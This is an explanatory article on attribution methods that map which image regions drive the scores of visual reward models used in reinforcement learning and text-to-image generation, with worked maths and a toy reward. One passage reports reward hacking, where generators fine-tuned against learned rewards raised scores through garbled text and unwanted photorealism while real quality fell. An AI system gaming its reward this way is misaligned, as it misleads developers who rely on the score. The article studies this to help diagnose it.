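# Gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution methods for explaining visual reward models

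## What is a visual reward model, and what does it mean for it to respond to part of an image?

A visual reward model is a machine-learning model that takes an image, often with a text prompt, and returns a single score that represents human preference or task success. Developers use these scores to train other systems, such as agents that play games and generators that make pictures from text. If one image gets 0.3 and another gets 0.9, the scores alone don't show whether the difference came from a face, the background or the overall colour.

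Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the reward model's score. They produce an attribution map, which assigns a number to each pixel or region. Gradient methods compute the map from the derivative of the score with respect to the image or to features inside the model. Perturbation methods alter or hide parts of the image and record how the score changes. Researchers developed both mainly on image classifiers, which assign an image to a category. Michaud, Gleave and Russell applied such methods to learned rewards in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) and knew of no earlier work that had done so.

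### Uses

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. A video game has a points total that can serve as the reward, but a task like cleaning a table has none. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to supply the reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the clip in which better things happened. The network learned to predict their choices, and the agent then learned to maximise the network's output. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations and used a learned reward to train agents on nine Atari games.

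Image generation has become the larger field of use for visual reward models. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, April 2026), a study of demographic bias in these models, lists the stages at which developers apply them: filtering training data, evaluating and fine-tuning generators, and choosing among finished images. Reward models are also used for noise optimisation, in which gradient steps adjust the random noise a generator starts from to raise the score, while the generator stays fixed.

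The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate many images for one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) found that human raters preferred images selected by their model, PickScore, over the plain generator's images 71.4% of the time. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) selected the best of 64 images in the same way, and also trained the generator directly by passing the gradient of the score back through the image into the generator's weights. This calculation includes the derivative of the score with respect to the image, which the simplest gradient attribution methods plot.

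A score's hidden dependences also do damage when a generator is trained against it. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev against PickScore and, separately, against their own reward model. In both cases the score kept rising while the real quality of the images levelled off and then fell, a failure known as reward hacking. The exploits they saw with learned rewards included garbled text that no one had asked for and excessive photorealism, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. An attribution map could in principle point to the garbled text, which occupies a definite place in the image, but a map of regions is poorly suited to showing photorealism, which is spread over the whole picture.

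### From two scores to a preference

R(I, p) is the reward model's score for image I under prompt p. A reward model for game frames takes no prompt, so its score is R(I).

Most training data consist of comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two images than to put a number on one. Training therefore needs a rule that links two scores to one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

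P(I₁ ≻ I₂ | p) = σ(R(I₁, p) − R(I₂, p)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers I₁ to I₂ as a picture of p. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken the rule to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If people preferred I_w to I_l, training minimises −log σ(R(I_w, p) − R(I_l, p)), which raises the score of I_w relative to that of I_l.

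The rule uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every image under a prompt would not change any predicted preference, so the level of a single score has no meaning on its own, and explaining a preference between two images is a different task from explaining one score. Published scales differ as a result. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports averages from 23.34 to 28.24 for the generators it compares on animation prompts, whereas ImageReward's averages on real users' prompts ranged from −1.24 to 0.26.

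The comparisons also contain no information about location within the image. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair in the main part of their data on aesthetics, match with the prompt and overall coherence. The resulting label records which image won, but not whether a hand, a shadow or the composition decided it, so a model trained on these labels can learn any visual property that predicts the winner.

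### The main designs

PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and the score is the inner product of the two vectors times a constant T:

R(I, p) = T · (E_txt(p) · E_img(I))

To build PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 583,747 choices that users of a public web app made between images. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model of similar size on 645,090 comparisons by hired annotators. In both models, the image encoder never receives the prompt, so the prompt can affect the score only through the final dot product of the image and text embeddings.

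ImageReward is built on a different model, BLIP, and combines image and text features earlier, through cross-attention. In cross-attention, the features of one input determine how much weight the features of the other receive. A small neural network then turns the combined features into a score. Xu and colleagues collected 136,892 comparisons to train and test ImageReward.

HPSv3 belongs to a later group built on vision-language models, which are large language models that also accept images. Ma and colleagues feed the image and the prompt into Qwen2-VL and attach a small network, called a score head, to its output. The head returns a mean and a spread, so the score is a bell curve rather than a single number. Training averages the Bradley–Terry rule over the curves for the two images being compared, which reduces the effect of inconsistent labels. The training set has 1.17 million comparisons.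 The reward model that Ban and colleagues built in 2026 uses the same approach on a larger scale, with a single linear layer on top of Qwen3.6-27B and training data of about 5 million votes from users of the Arena comparison site.

Reward models for games are much smaller. The Atari network of Christiano and colleagues takes the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and passes them through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The result goes through a layer of 64 units, and the network then outputs a score. Michaud and colleagues also used convolutional networks on frames of this size, but trained them on the game's true reward instead of human choices.

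Some reward models, such as VisionReward (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), fit none of these descriptions. VisionReward has a vision-language model answer a list of yes-or-no questions about the image and adds a fixed weight for each "yes". The sum shows which questions raised the score, but not which regions of the image produced the answers. It also stays constant until an answer flips, so its derivative with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient methods no useful information. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) notes that passing gradients through vision-language rewards is often impractical when they rely on generating text. A score head avoids that problem because every step from pixels to score is then differentiable.

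### Which designs are current in 2026

The CLIP scorers of 2023 are still in use. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses PickScore, plain CLIP similarity and HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, directly as training rewards. Ban and colleagues used PickScore as one of their two preference rewards in October. Abdel Magid and colleagues count ImageReward among the widely used models, and *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) includes it in a comparison of public reward models for training systems that fill in missing parts of images.

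New models mostly have vision-language backbones. HPSv3 is a common point of comparison, though it is not trusted. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three generators with a successor model gave stronger and more stable results. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) tried HPSv3 as a training reward, found that it favoured attractive images that did not follow the prompt, and switched to Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model that compared images in pairs. Large generator projects now tend to split the reward into separate scores. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate reward model for each dimension of quality, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) has four, for match with the prompt, aesthetics, rendered text and naturalness. Anyone presenting an attribution map for such a system has to state which score it explains.

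The convolutional game rewards are research models from 2017 to 2020. They matter here because the early attribution work on reward models used them.

### Three meanings of "responds to this region"

Suppose a reward model gives a high score to a picture of two dogs on a beach for the prompt "a dog on a beach". Saying that the score responds to the dog on the left can mean three different things.

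Responding to a region can mean that the score changes when the region changes slightly. For example, R(I, p) might rise or fall if the dog's coat were a shade darker. The derivative of the score with respect to the region's pixels measures this sensitivity, but only for images almost identical to the original. Some of this sensitivity is unwelcome. Ban and colleagues added random colour shifts and pixel noise to their training images to make the reward less dependent on such low-level statistics.

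Responding to part of an image can mean that the score drops if that part is removed. The measure is then R(I, p) − R(I′, p), where I′ is the same picture without the dog. The removed region has to be filled with something, such as black, grey, a blur, or sand and sea painted in by another model. The filled-in image is called the reference input, and the result depends on which fill is chosen. Michaud and colleagues distinguish removal from slight change in their own methods, interpreting the gradient as local sensitivity to small changes and blurring as a test of what happens when the model loses the information in a region.

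Or it can mean that the region accounts for a share of the score. Here the aim is to divide a total among all the regions. With I₀ for an image made up entirely of reference input, the shares φ₁, …, φₙ should satisfy

φ₁ + … + φₙ = R(I, p) − R(I₀, p)

This property is called completeness. The total is a difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined cancels out.

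These measures can give different results for the same dog. If one clearly visible dog is enough for a high score, slightly darkening a dog's coat won't change the score, and neither will hiding the left dog, because the right one is still visible. But hiding both may remove most of the score, and any fair division of that loss would assign part of it to each dog. Conversely, the score may shift with every faint change in the texture of a patch of sand, even if the patch contributes nothing overall.

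### Where a person sees a fault

Asking where the picture is wrong is separate from all three. A human fault map records where people marked an image as flawed or as not matching its prompt, while an attribution map describes the model's score. If a reward model ignores a six-fingered hand, an attribution map that leaves the hand blank is accurate, even though the model has missed a flaw.

Reward models can miss faults that people see. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) assembled 365 pairs of images in which one image followed the layout in the prompt and the other broke part of it, for instance by swapping two objects. Guessing would pick the correct image half the time. PickScore picked it in 50.9% of pairs, ImageReward in 47.9%, HPSv2.1 in 46.3% and HPSv3 in 65.2%. The three older models did not reliably penalize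 the layout errors. A person would mark the misplaced object, but a faithful attribution map should not show it lowering the score if the model did not penalize it.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested the same weakness by comparing scores for the same image under a correct and an incorrect description. When the descriptions concerned where objects were, PickScore chose correctly 50.6% of the time, HPSv2 50.0% and HPSv3 85.9%. Su and colleagues give HPSv3's base as the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reached 97.0%, and they conclude that preference training weakened the ability. Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL as the base, so part of that gap may reflect the difference between the two releases.

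*WeLM-Image* describes a detector trained to find deformed content. It also reports that a vision-language model, when told the rough type of deformation, could write explanations that locate the defect. These explanations don't establish whether the reward score depends on the defective area, which has to be tested on the score itself.

### A toy reward

Real reward models are too complex for anyone to know in advance what a correct attribution map would look like. A small artificial reward gets round this, because its formula shows every dependence. Take an image with four regions, whose brightnesses a, b, c and d each lie between 0 and 1, and no prompt:

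R = min(1, 2a) + min(1, b + c) + 0.1 sin(10πd)

The image to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), with all four regions fully bright. Its score is 2.

The term min(1, 2a) represents a feature that raises the score only up to a point. It rises until a reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, which is called saturation. The term min(1, b + c) represents duplicate evidence, like the two dogs. Either region at full brightness is enough to bring the term to its maximum of 1. The last term is a fine ripple that represents sensitivity to tiny changes with no net effect. As d goes from 0 to 1, it swings up and down five times, stays within 0.1 of zero, and returns to its starting value.

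## How do gradient methods turn a score into a map of the image?

A neural network computes its score through a chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative. Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives, working back from the score towards the input. During training, the calculation stops at the network's weights. Gradient methods continue it to the image, which gives one derivative for every colour value of every pixel.

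### The raw gradient

The simplest map plots the derivative itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by analogy with a linear model. If a score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but for an image J very close to the image I, a linear function comes near it:

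R(J, p) ≈ R(I, p) + Σᵢ gᵢ (Jᵢ − Iᵢ), where gᵢ = ∂R(I, p)/∂Iᵢ

The index i runs over all the colour values, three per pixel. One forward pass gives the score and one backward pass gives every gᵢ. Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute value of each gᵢ and assigned each pixel the largest of its three. Their model was an image classifier trained without object positions, and they used its maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. With five guesses allowed per image, their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which was trained on object positions.

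Dropping the signs loses little information about whether a region is good or bad, because a negative derivative means only that brightening the pixel would lower the score. In an example from *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both are equally good evidence for "ball". Likewise, a negative gradient on a hand does not show that a reward model penalises the hand.

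For the scorers built on CLIP, the derivative has a simple form:

∂R/∂Iᵢ = T · (E_txt(p) · ∂E_img(I)/∂Iᵢ)

The text vector determines which changes in the image vector affect the score, and T only rescales the map. Differentiation removes the additive constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) plots nearly the same quantity in its appendix, the absolute gradient of the image–text similarity, for five CLIP and BLIP models. With long, detailed descriptions, the maps covered several regions of the image instead of one dominant object. These were retrieval models, but the reward models PickScore and HPSv2 compute their scores in the same way.

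For the toy reward at (1, 1, 1, 1), the raw gradient is (0, 0, 0, π). Region a gets 0 because min(1, 2a) is flat for a above 0.5. Regions b and c get 0 because their sum is 2, and min(1, b + c) is flat once the sum exceeds 1. Region d gets π because the derivative of its ripple is π cos(10πd), which equals π at d = 1. The map therefore marks only d, the one region that adds nothing to the score.

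### Gradient times input

A derivative measures how fast the score changes per unit of brightness, not how much the brightness already present adds to the score. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of that contribution, at no extra cost:

φᵢ = Iᵢ · gᵢ

In a linear model, the product Iᵢgᵢ is exactly what pixel i contributes to the score, its value times its weight. For other models, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. This follows from setting every Jᵢ to 0 in the approximation above, which gives a predicted drop in the score of Σᵢ Iᵢgᵢ.

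The estimate is accurate only if the score stays close to linear all the way down to black, which the toy reward does not. All four brightnesses are 1, so the map is again (0, 0, 0, π). According to the map, blackening d should lower the score by 3.14, but the true change is 0. Blackening a should change nothing, but it lowers the score by 1.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives every pixel with the value 0 a value of 0 in the map. As Smilkov and colleagues note, the map can therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the model recognises the ball correctly. The multiplication can also copy sharp edges from the picture into the map where the gradient has none, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

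### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps are also speckled, and multiplying by the input does not remove the cause. Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph and moved it through a series of changes so small that the first and last versions looked identical. The classifier gave the correct label throughout, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply. They conjectured that much of the speckle comes from these local swings, and proposed averaging over them:

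ĝᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂R(I + εₖ, p)/∂Iᵢ, with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

This method adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats with fresh noise and averages the gradients. Noise of 10–20% of the range from the darkest to the brightest value worked best on the classifier tested. The maps changed little beyond 50 samples, so each map takes about 50 forward and backward passes. In a random sample of 200 images, the averaged maps were judged by eye to be more coherent than raw gradients or integrated gradients, but a cleaner map may not describe the model more accurately.

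On the toy reward, averaging nearby gradients with noise of σ = 0.1 smooths out the ripple, shrinking the value for d from π to π · e^(−(10πσ)²/2), or about 0.02. The other three regions stay at practically 0 because the flat stretch is too wide for noise of this size, which almost never pushes a below 0.5 or b + c below 1. Doubling the noise raises the value for a to only 0.01.

### Integrated gradients

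Saturation was the problem that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, set out to solve. Their example is a function equal to min(1, x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2 but is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there gives x no credit for the rise. Their remedy is to collect the gradient along the whole route from a reference input I₀ to the image:

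φᵢ = (Iᵢ − I₀ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂R(I₀ + t(I − I₀), p)/∂Iᵢ dt

With a black reference input, the route fades the image in from black at t = 0, through half brightness at t = 0.5, to the full image at t = 1. A pixel's attribution is its average gradient along this route multiplied by its total change in value.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(t) = R(I₀ + t(I − I₀), p) be the score at stage t of the fade. By the chain rule,

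h′(t) = Σᵢ (Iᵢ − I₀ᵢ) · ∂R(I₀ + t(I − I₀), p)/∂Iᵢ

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1, term by term, gives Σᵢ φᵢ. Integrating the left side gives h(1) − h(0), by the fundamental theorem. Therefore

Σᵢ φᵢ = R(I, p) − R(I₀, p)

The score may have corners, as it does in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, but it must not jump. VisionReward's score changes only in jumps, so its attributions would add up to zero no matter how much the score changed.

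For the toy reward, the fade from black sets all four regions to brightness t, and integrated gradients gives (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0):

- Region a has a derivative of 2 until t = 0.5 and 0 afterwards. The average is 1, the full value of its term.
- Regions b and c each have a derivative of 1 until t = 0.5, when their sum reaches 1, and 0 afterwards. Each averages 0.5, so the two split the credit for their shared term.
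- Region d has the derivative π cos(10πt), which completes five full cycles during the fade and averages 0.

The total is 2, which matches the score of 2 for the image minus 0 for black.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced stages, each requiring one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 stages usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference in scores. This check catches the error when the toy reward is sampled at only five stages, t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Every sample lands where the ripple's slope is exactly π, so the attributions are (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 3.14), which add up to 4.74 instead of 2.

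Sundararajan and colleagues also advise choosing a reference input with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the score itself. This suits classifiers better than reward models, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. A black image that scores 0 is no more neutral than one that scores −1.5. Summing the pixel attributions within a region preserves completeness, but taking their absolute values first, as many plotting routines do, breaks it.

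Other routes from the reference input to the image also satisfy completeness, but they can divide the score differently. If b in the toy image reached full brightness before c began to brighten, b would get 1 and c would get 0. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it treats interchangeable features equally, and argued that no other single path always does so. The same formula appears in economics as the Aumann–Shapley method of sharing costs, a continuous relative of the Shapley value. Researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. They give four replacement proofs, each with a different set of requirements that only integrated gradients meets within a class of methods. None of these proofs determines which reference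 input to use.

The method is still in use. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies it to a driving model's planned path across seven camera views to check by eye whether a more efficient image encoder keeps the original's visual cues.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a few months older than integrated gradients and addresses a different problem with pixel gradients. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) showed a classifier a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the fine-grained pixel maps for "cat" and "dog" looked nearly identical. Their method stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where features correspond to object parts but still have a position in the image.

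Such a layer produces a stack of feature maps, or channels. Write Aᵏᵤᵥ for the strength of feature k at position (u, v), and Z for the number of positions. Grad-CAM computes one weight per channel and then a weighted sum:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵤᵥ ∂R/∂Aᵏᵤᵥ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The weight αₖ measures how much strengthening feature k changes the score, on average. The sum L is large where features with positive weights are strong. Enlarging L to the size of the image produces the map. This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, the least computation of any method here. Selvaraju and colleagues state that the output can be any differentiable quantity, so a reward can replace the class score.

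On the ImageNet localisation task, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had an error of 56.5% with one guess, against 61.1% for raw gradients on the same classifier. But the Grad-CAM maps were coarser. They had 14 by 14 cells, so for an input of 224 by 224 pixels each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide, which is too large to separate one finger from the next.

The final ReLU needs more care when explaining a reward than a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other categories in the picture. A reward model has no other categories, and a negative value may mark what a developer is looking for, such as a deformed face that lowers the score. Keeping the signs, or explaining −R, restores such regions. Averaging the gradient over positions can also hide a feature that raises the score on the left of the image and lowers it on the right, because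 its weight may be near zero. The map's values also do not add up to the score or to any difference between scores.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Most current reward models encode images with vision transformers, which lack the kind of convolutional layer Grad-CAM needs. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. In every layer, several attention heads work in parallel, each using different weights to pass information between tokens. Many of these encoders also add a summary token, which has no position in the image and supplies the final output.

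To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, researchers usually take the tokens at some layer, discard the summary token, arrange the rest on the patch grid and treat each entry of the vectors as a channel. Others use the attention weights from the summary token to the patches, with the heads as channels. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in a standard transformer layer that could supply the feature maps. The channel weights can come from the average gradient over the patches or from the gradient at the summary token. Across the twelve layers of the common model ViT-B/16, these choices already give 144 combinations, and a paper could call any of them Grad-CAM.

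The map depends on the place and layer it is computed from. Wall and colleagues computed maps from all six places in every layer for one photograph of a terrier that the model classified correctly. Some maps concentrated on the dog, some on its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer. In the last layer, weights averaged over the patches could leave the map nearly blank, because the output is computed from the summary token alone and the final patch tokens don't affect it. A reward model whose image encoder reads its output from a summary token has the same problem.

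Researchers rarely report which version they used. In April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched for papers since 2021 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and found 175 in major computer vision, machine learning and open-access venues. Of these, 101 (58%) cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited no source for the method. Only 26 (15%) justified the adaptation to transformers or cited work that did, and those 26 used 13 different procedures. The search covered selected venues, so the percentages may not hold for the whole literature.

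Gradient methods involve more choices when the model also takes text. In a cross-attention layer, which combines image and text, most of the quantities correspond to words and have no position in the image. Wall and colleagues find that only the image tokens entering the layer and the attention weights from words to patches keep the patch layout. For a BLIP model that scores how well an image matches a caption, they made a separate map for each word and found that the highlighted area depended on both the word and the layer. The same choices arise for ImageReward, which is also built on BLIP, so a "Grad-CAM map of ImageReward" could refer to several different calculations unless its maker specifies the layer, the features, the words and the way of combining them.

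CLIP-based scorers have no cross-attention, and gradient methods usually target the similarity between the image and the text. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç et al., 2026) describes Grad-CAM as successful for this target and mentions LeGrad, which traces gradients to the patch tokens inside a vision transformer. Another adaptation, Grad-ECLIP, is designed for CLIP's transformer version.

### Gradient-weighted attention in vision-language models

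Attention weights look like a ready-made map, since they record how much each token takes from each image patch. But a head can attend strongly to a patch without affecting the score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, therefore multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight:

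Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here, A is the table of attention weights for one head, ∇A contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight, ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative results with zero. If a head attends to a patch without influencing the output, the derivative is zero, so that attention contributes nothing.

The next step is to follow information through the layers, since a token in layer 20 already contains a mixture of earlier tokens. The method keeps a relevance table M. It starts as the identity matrix, which means that every token represents only itself, and each layer updates it:

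M ← M + Ā · M

The added M stands for the connection that carries each token past the attention step unchanged. After the last layer, the row for the token that produces the output has one value for each image patch. Models with cross-attention need extra tables to track links between words and patches. One backward pass computes all the derivatives.

For a reward model with a score head, such as HPSv3, the natural target is the predicted mean score, and the row to read is the one for the token the head takes as input. This setting is easier than the one most recent work addresses. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects that gradient methods suit models with a single output but become awkward when a model generates text one token after another, and it also objects to their computing time. The first objection does not apply to a score head, which has a single output.

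Gong and colleagues instead add up each patch's direct contribution to the output through the attention layers, which requires no backward pass. They tested maps on the text output of Qwen2.5-VL-3B by deleting the highest-ranked pixels. With 30% deleted, the model's normalised confidence in its original captions was 78.3 under Grad-CAM's ranking and 50.3 under theirs (lower is better). When they added pixels to a blank image instead, Grad-CAM did better than raw attention. They did not test Chefer and colleagues' method, and they evaluated the maps on captions rather than rewards.

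Gradient-weighted attention, like Grad-CAM, has several variants. *WISH* (2026) describes a baseline that removes negative products before summing over heads and layers. The version in *DEX-AR* (2026) sums over the heads within each layer before removing negatives. If two heads have products of 3 and −2 for the same patch, the first order gives 3 and the second gives 1. *GRAF-VLA* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, weights the heads unequally and favours later layers unless the gradients point strongly to an earlier one. All of these variants discard negative evidence at some stage, so they are better at showing what raises a score than what lowers it.

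### What gradients need in order to reach the pixels

An image goes through several steps before it enters a reward model, and a map of the original pixels requires the derivative of each step. Resizing is usually easy to differentiate. Bilinear resizing makes each new pixel a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original, and those weights are the derivatives. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies some pixels and skips the rest, so the skipped pixels get a gradient of zero, as do any pixels that cropping removes.

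The obstacle is more often the software. Image libraries commonly resize pictures as whole numbers from 0 to 255, outside the system that tracks derivatives, and rounding to whole numbers has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. A developer can rewrite these steps with differentiable operations, which are also needed to train a generator through the reward. Alternatively, the developer can compute the gradient for the preprocessed image and enlarge the resulting map, which will have no more detail than that image.

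Normalisation subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a measure of spread. Its derivative is constant within each channel, so it rescales the raw gradient. It affects gradient times input more, because zero means black in ordinary pixel values but usually means the average colour after normalisation. Shrikumar and colleagues used zeros after preprocessing as their reference input, so their maps do not necessarily measure distance from black. Integrated gradients gives the same result with or without normalisation, as long as the reference input is normalised in the same way as the image. Cutting the image into patches only rearranges numbers, and the step that turns patches into tokens is typically linear, so gradients pass through both.

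Gradient methods require access to the model's weights. With that access, a few backward passes are enough to produce a map, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes. A commercial model available only through an interface, such as the Gemini model that some developers now use to compare images, returns an answer but no derivatives. Estimating the derivatives by changing one value at a time would take 150,528 extra queries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Hiding whole regions takes far fewer queries and requires only the model's scores.

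## When do gradient maps change too much, or too little?

An attribution map should change when the model's use of the image changes, and otherwise stay the same. Some gradient maps change when the image and the score barely change, and some stay the same after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers. Researchers have tested this almost entirely on image classifiers, so applying the results to visual reward models requires further argument.

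### Noise in the gradient

Region d of the toy reward shows how a map can change too much. Its ripple, 0.1 sin(10πd), adds or subtracts at most 0.1 from the score. Darkening d from 1 to 0.9 leaves the score at exactly 2, but the raw gradient for d flips from π to −π. Each differentiation multiplies the ripple's height by 10π (about 31), so a wave that hardly affects the score can dominate the map.

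Deep networks can have this kind of fine structure without a sine term in their formula. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks that take one number as input and output another, with random weights and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives looked like white noise, in which one value gives no information about the next.

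The explanation comes from counting routes through the network. The derivative is a sum over all routes on which every ReLU unit is switched on. For a typical pair of inputs, half the units in a layer are on for one input, and half of those are also on for the other. A route through L layers that is on for one input therefore has a 1 in 2^L chance of being on for both, and the correlation between the two derivatives is

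1/2^L

The correlation is about 0.001 for 10 layers and 0.00000006 for 24. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline. In networks that also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, and is about 0.1 after 100 layers.

These figures describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to lessen during training. Their proofs cover fully connected ReLU networks, not transformers. But vision transformers have skip connections throughout, so the gradients of reward models built on them probably shatter less than those of a plain network of the same depth.

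### Small changes to a photograph

Trained networks also have unstable gradients. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, in 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier SqueezeNet had labelled correctly. The labels stayed the same and the classifier's confidence hardly changed, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of raw gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network.

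This result is less worrying when a map is read by region. Ghorbani and colleagues report in an appendix that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, though small pockets were sensitive. The total attribution for a face or a hand should therefore be more stable than the ranking of single pixels. Both their paper and *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) also show that people can deliberately manipulate maps without changing the model's prediction.

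For a small change δ to the image, the change in the gradient is approximately

∇R(I + δ, p) − ∇R(I, p) ≈ Hδ

where H is the table of second derivatives of the score. If the score curves sharply, H is large and the map changes quickly. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the fault lies with the network and not with the attribution method. The raw gradient measures sensitivity at one exact image, and it can be correct for both the original and the altered photograph. An unstable map may therefore be an accurate description of an unstable reward. This is useful to know when a developer plans to train a generator on the reward's gradient.

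Perturbation maps can also change too much. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added slight noise to a handwritten digit and found that the maps varied considerably even though the classifier's probability barely changed. The maps that changed most included those from occlusion and from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's scores for partly hidden copies of the image.

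### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed how a picture is stored instead of what it shows. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with black stored as 0 and white as 1. It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and reached 98.3% accuracy. They then made a copy for digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. The copy kept all the weights and differed only in the constants, or biases, of its first layer. For a unit with weights w and bias b, and a shift m, the new bias is b − w·m, which cancels the shift:

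w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

All later layers receive the same values as before, so the two networks give identical outputs and gradients for every digit.

Raw gradient maps passed the test because they were the same for both networks. Gradient times input failed because it gives 0 to any pixel stored as 0. Those pixels are the black background for the original network and the white stroke for the copy. Integrated gradients passed when the reference input was a black image in each network's own encoding, but failed when it was all zeros, because zero encodes black for one network and white for the other. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

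Kindermans and colleagues also tried shifting the input by a checkerboard pattern, and integrated gradients then failed with every reference input they tested. Adding the same checkerboard to the reference input would have fixed this, because the method uses only the difference between the image and the reference. The failure therefore comes from keeping the same reference input after the shift, when it no longer depicts the same thing.

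Normalisation raises the same issue for reward models. A gradient-times-input map depends on whether we treat normalisation as part of the model or as image preprocessing, but the score is the same either way.

### Can the gradient of a reward be arbitrary?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make a more general argument about classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score fᵢ(I), called a logit, for each class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

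P(i | I) = exp(fᵢ(I)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(I))

Adding the same function of the image, g(I), to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(I)), which cancels. Every probability stays the same for every image, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g(I). Because g can be any function, the gradient map of a single logit can take any form without changing the classifier's predictions.

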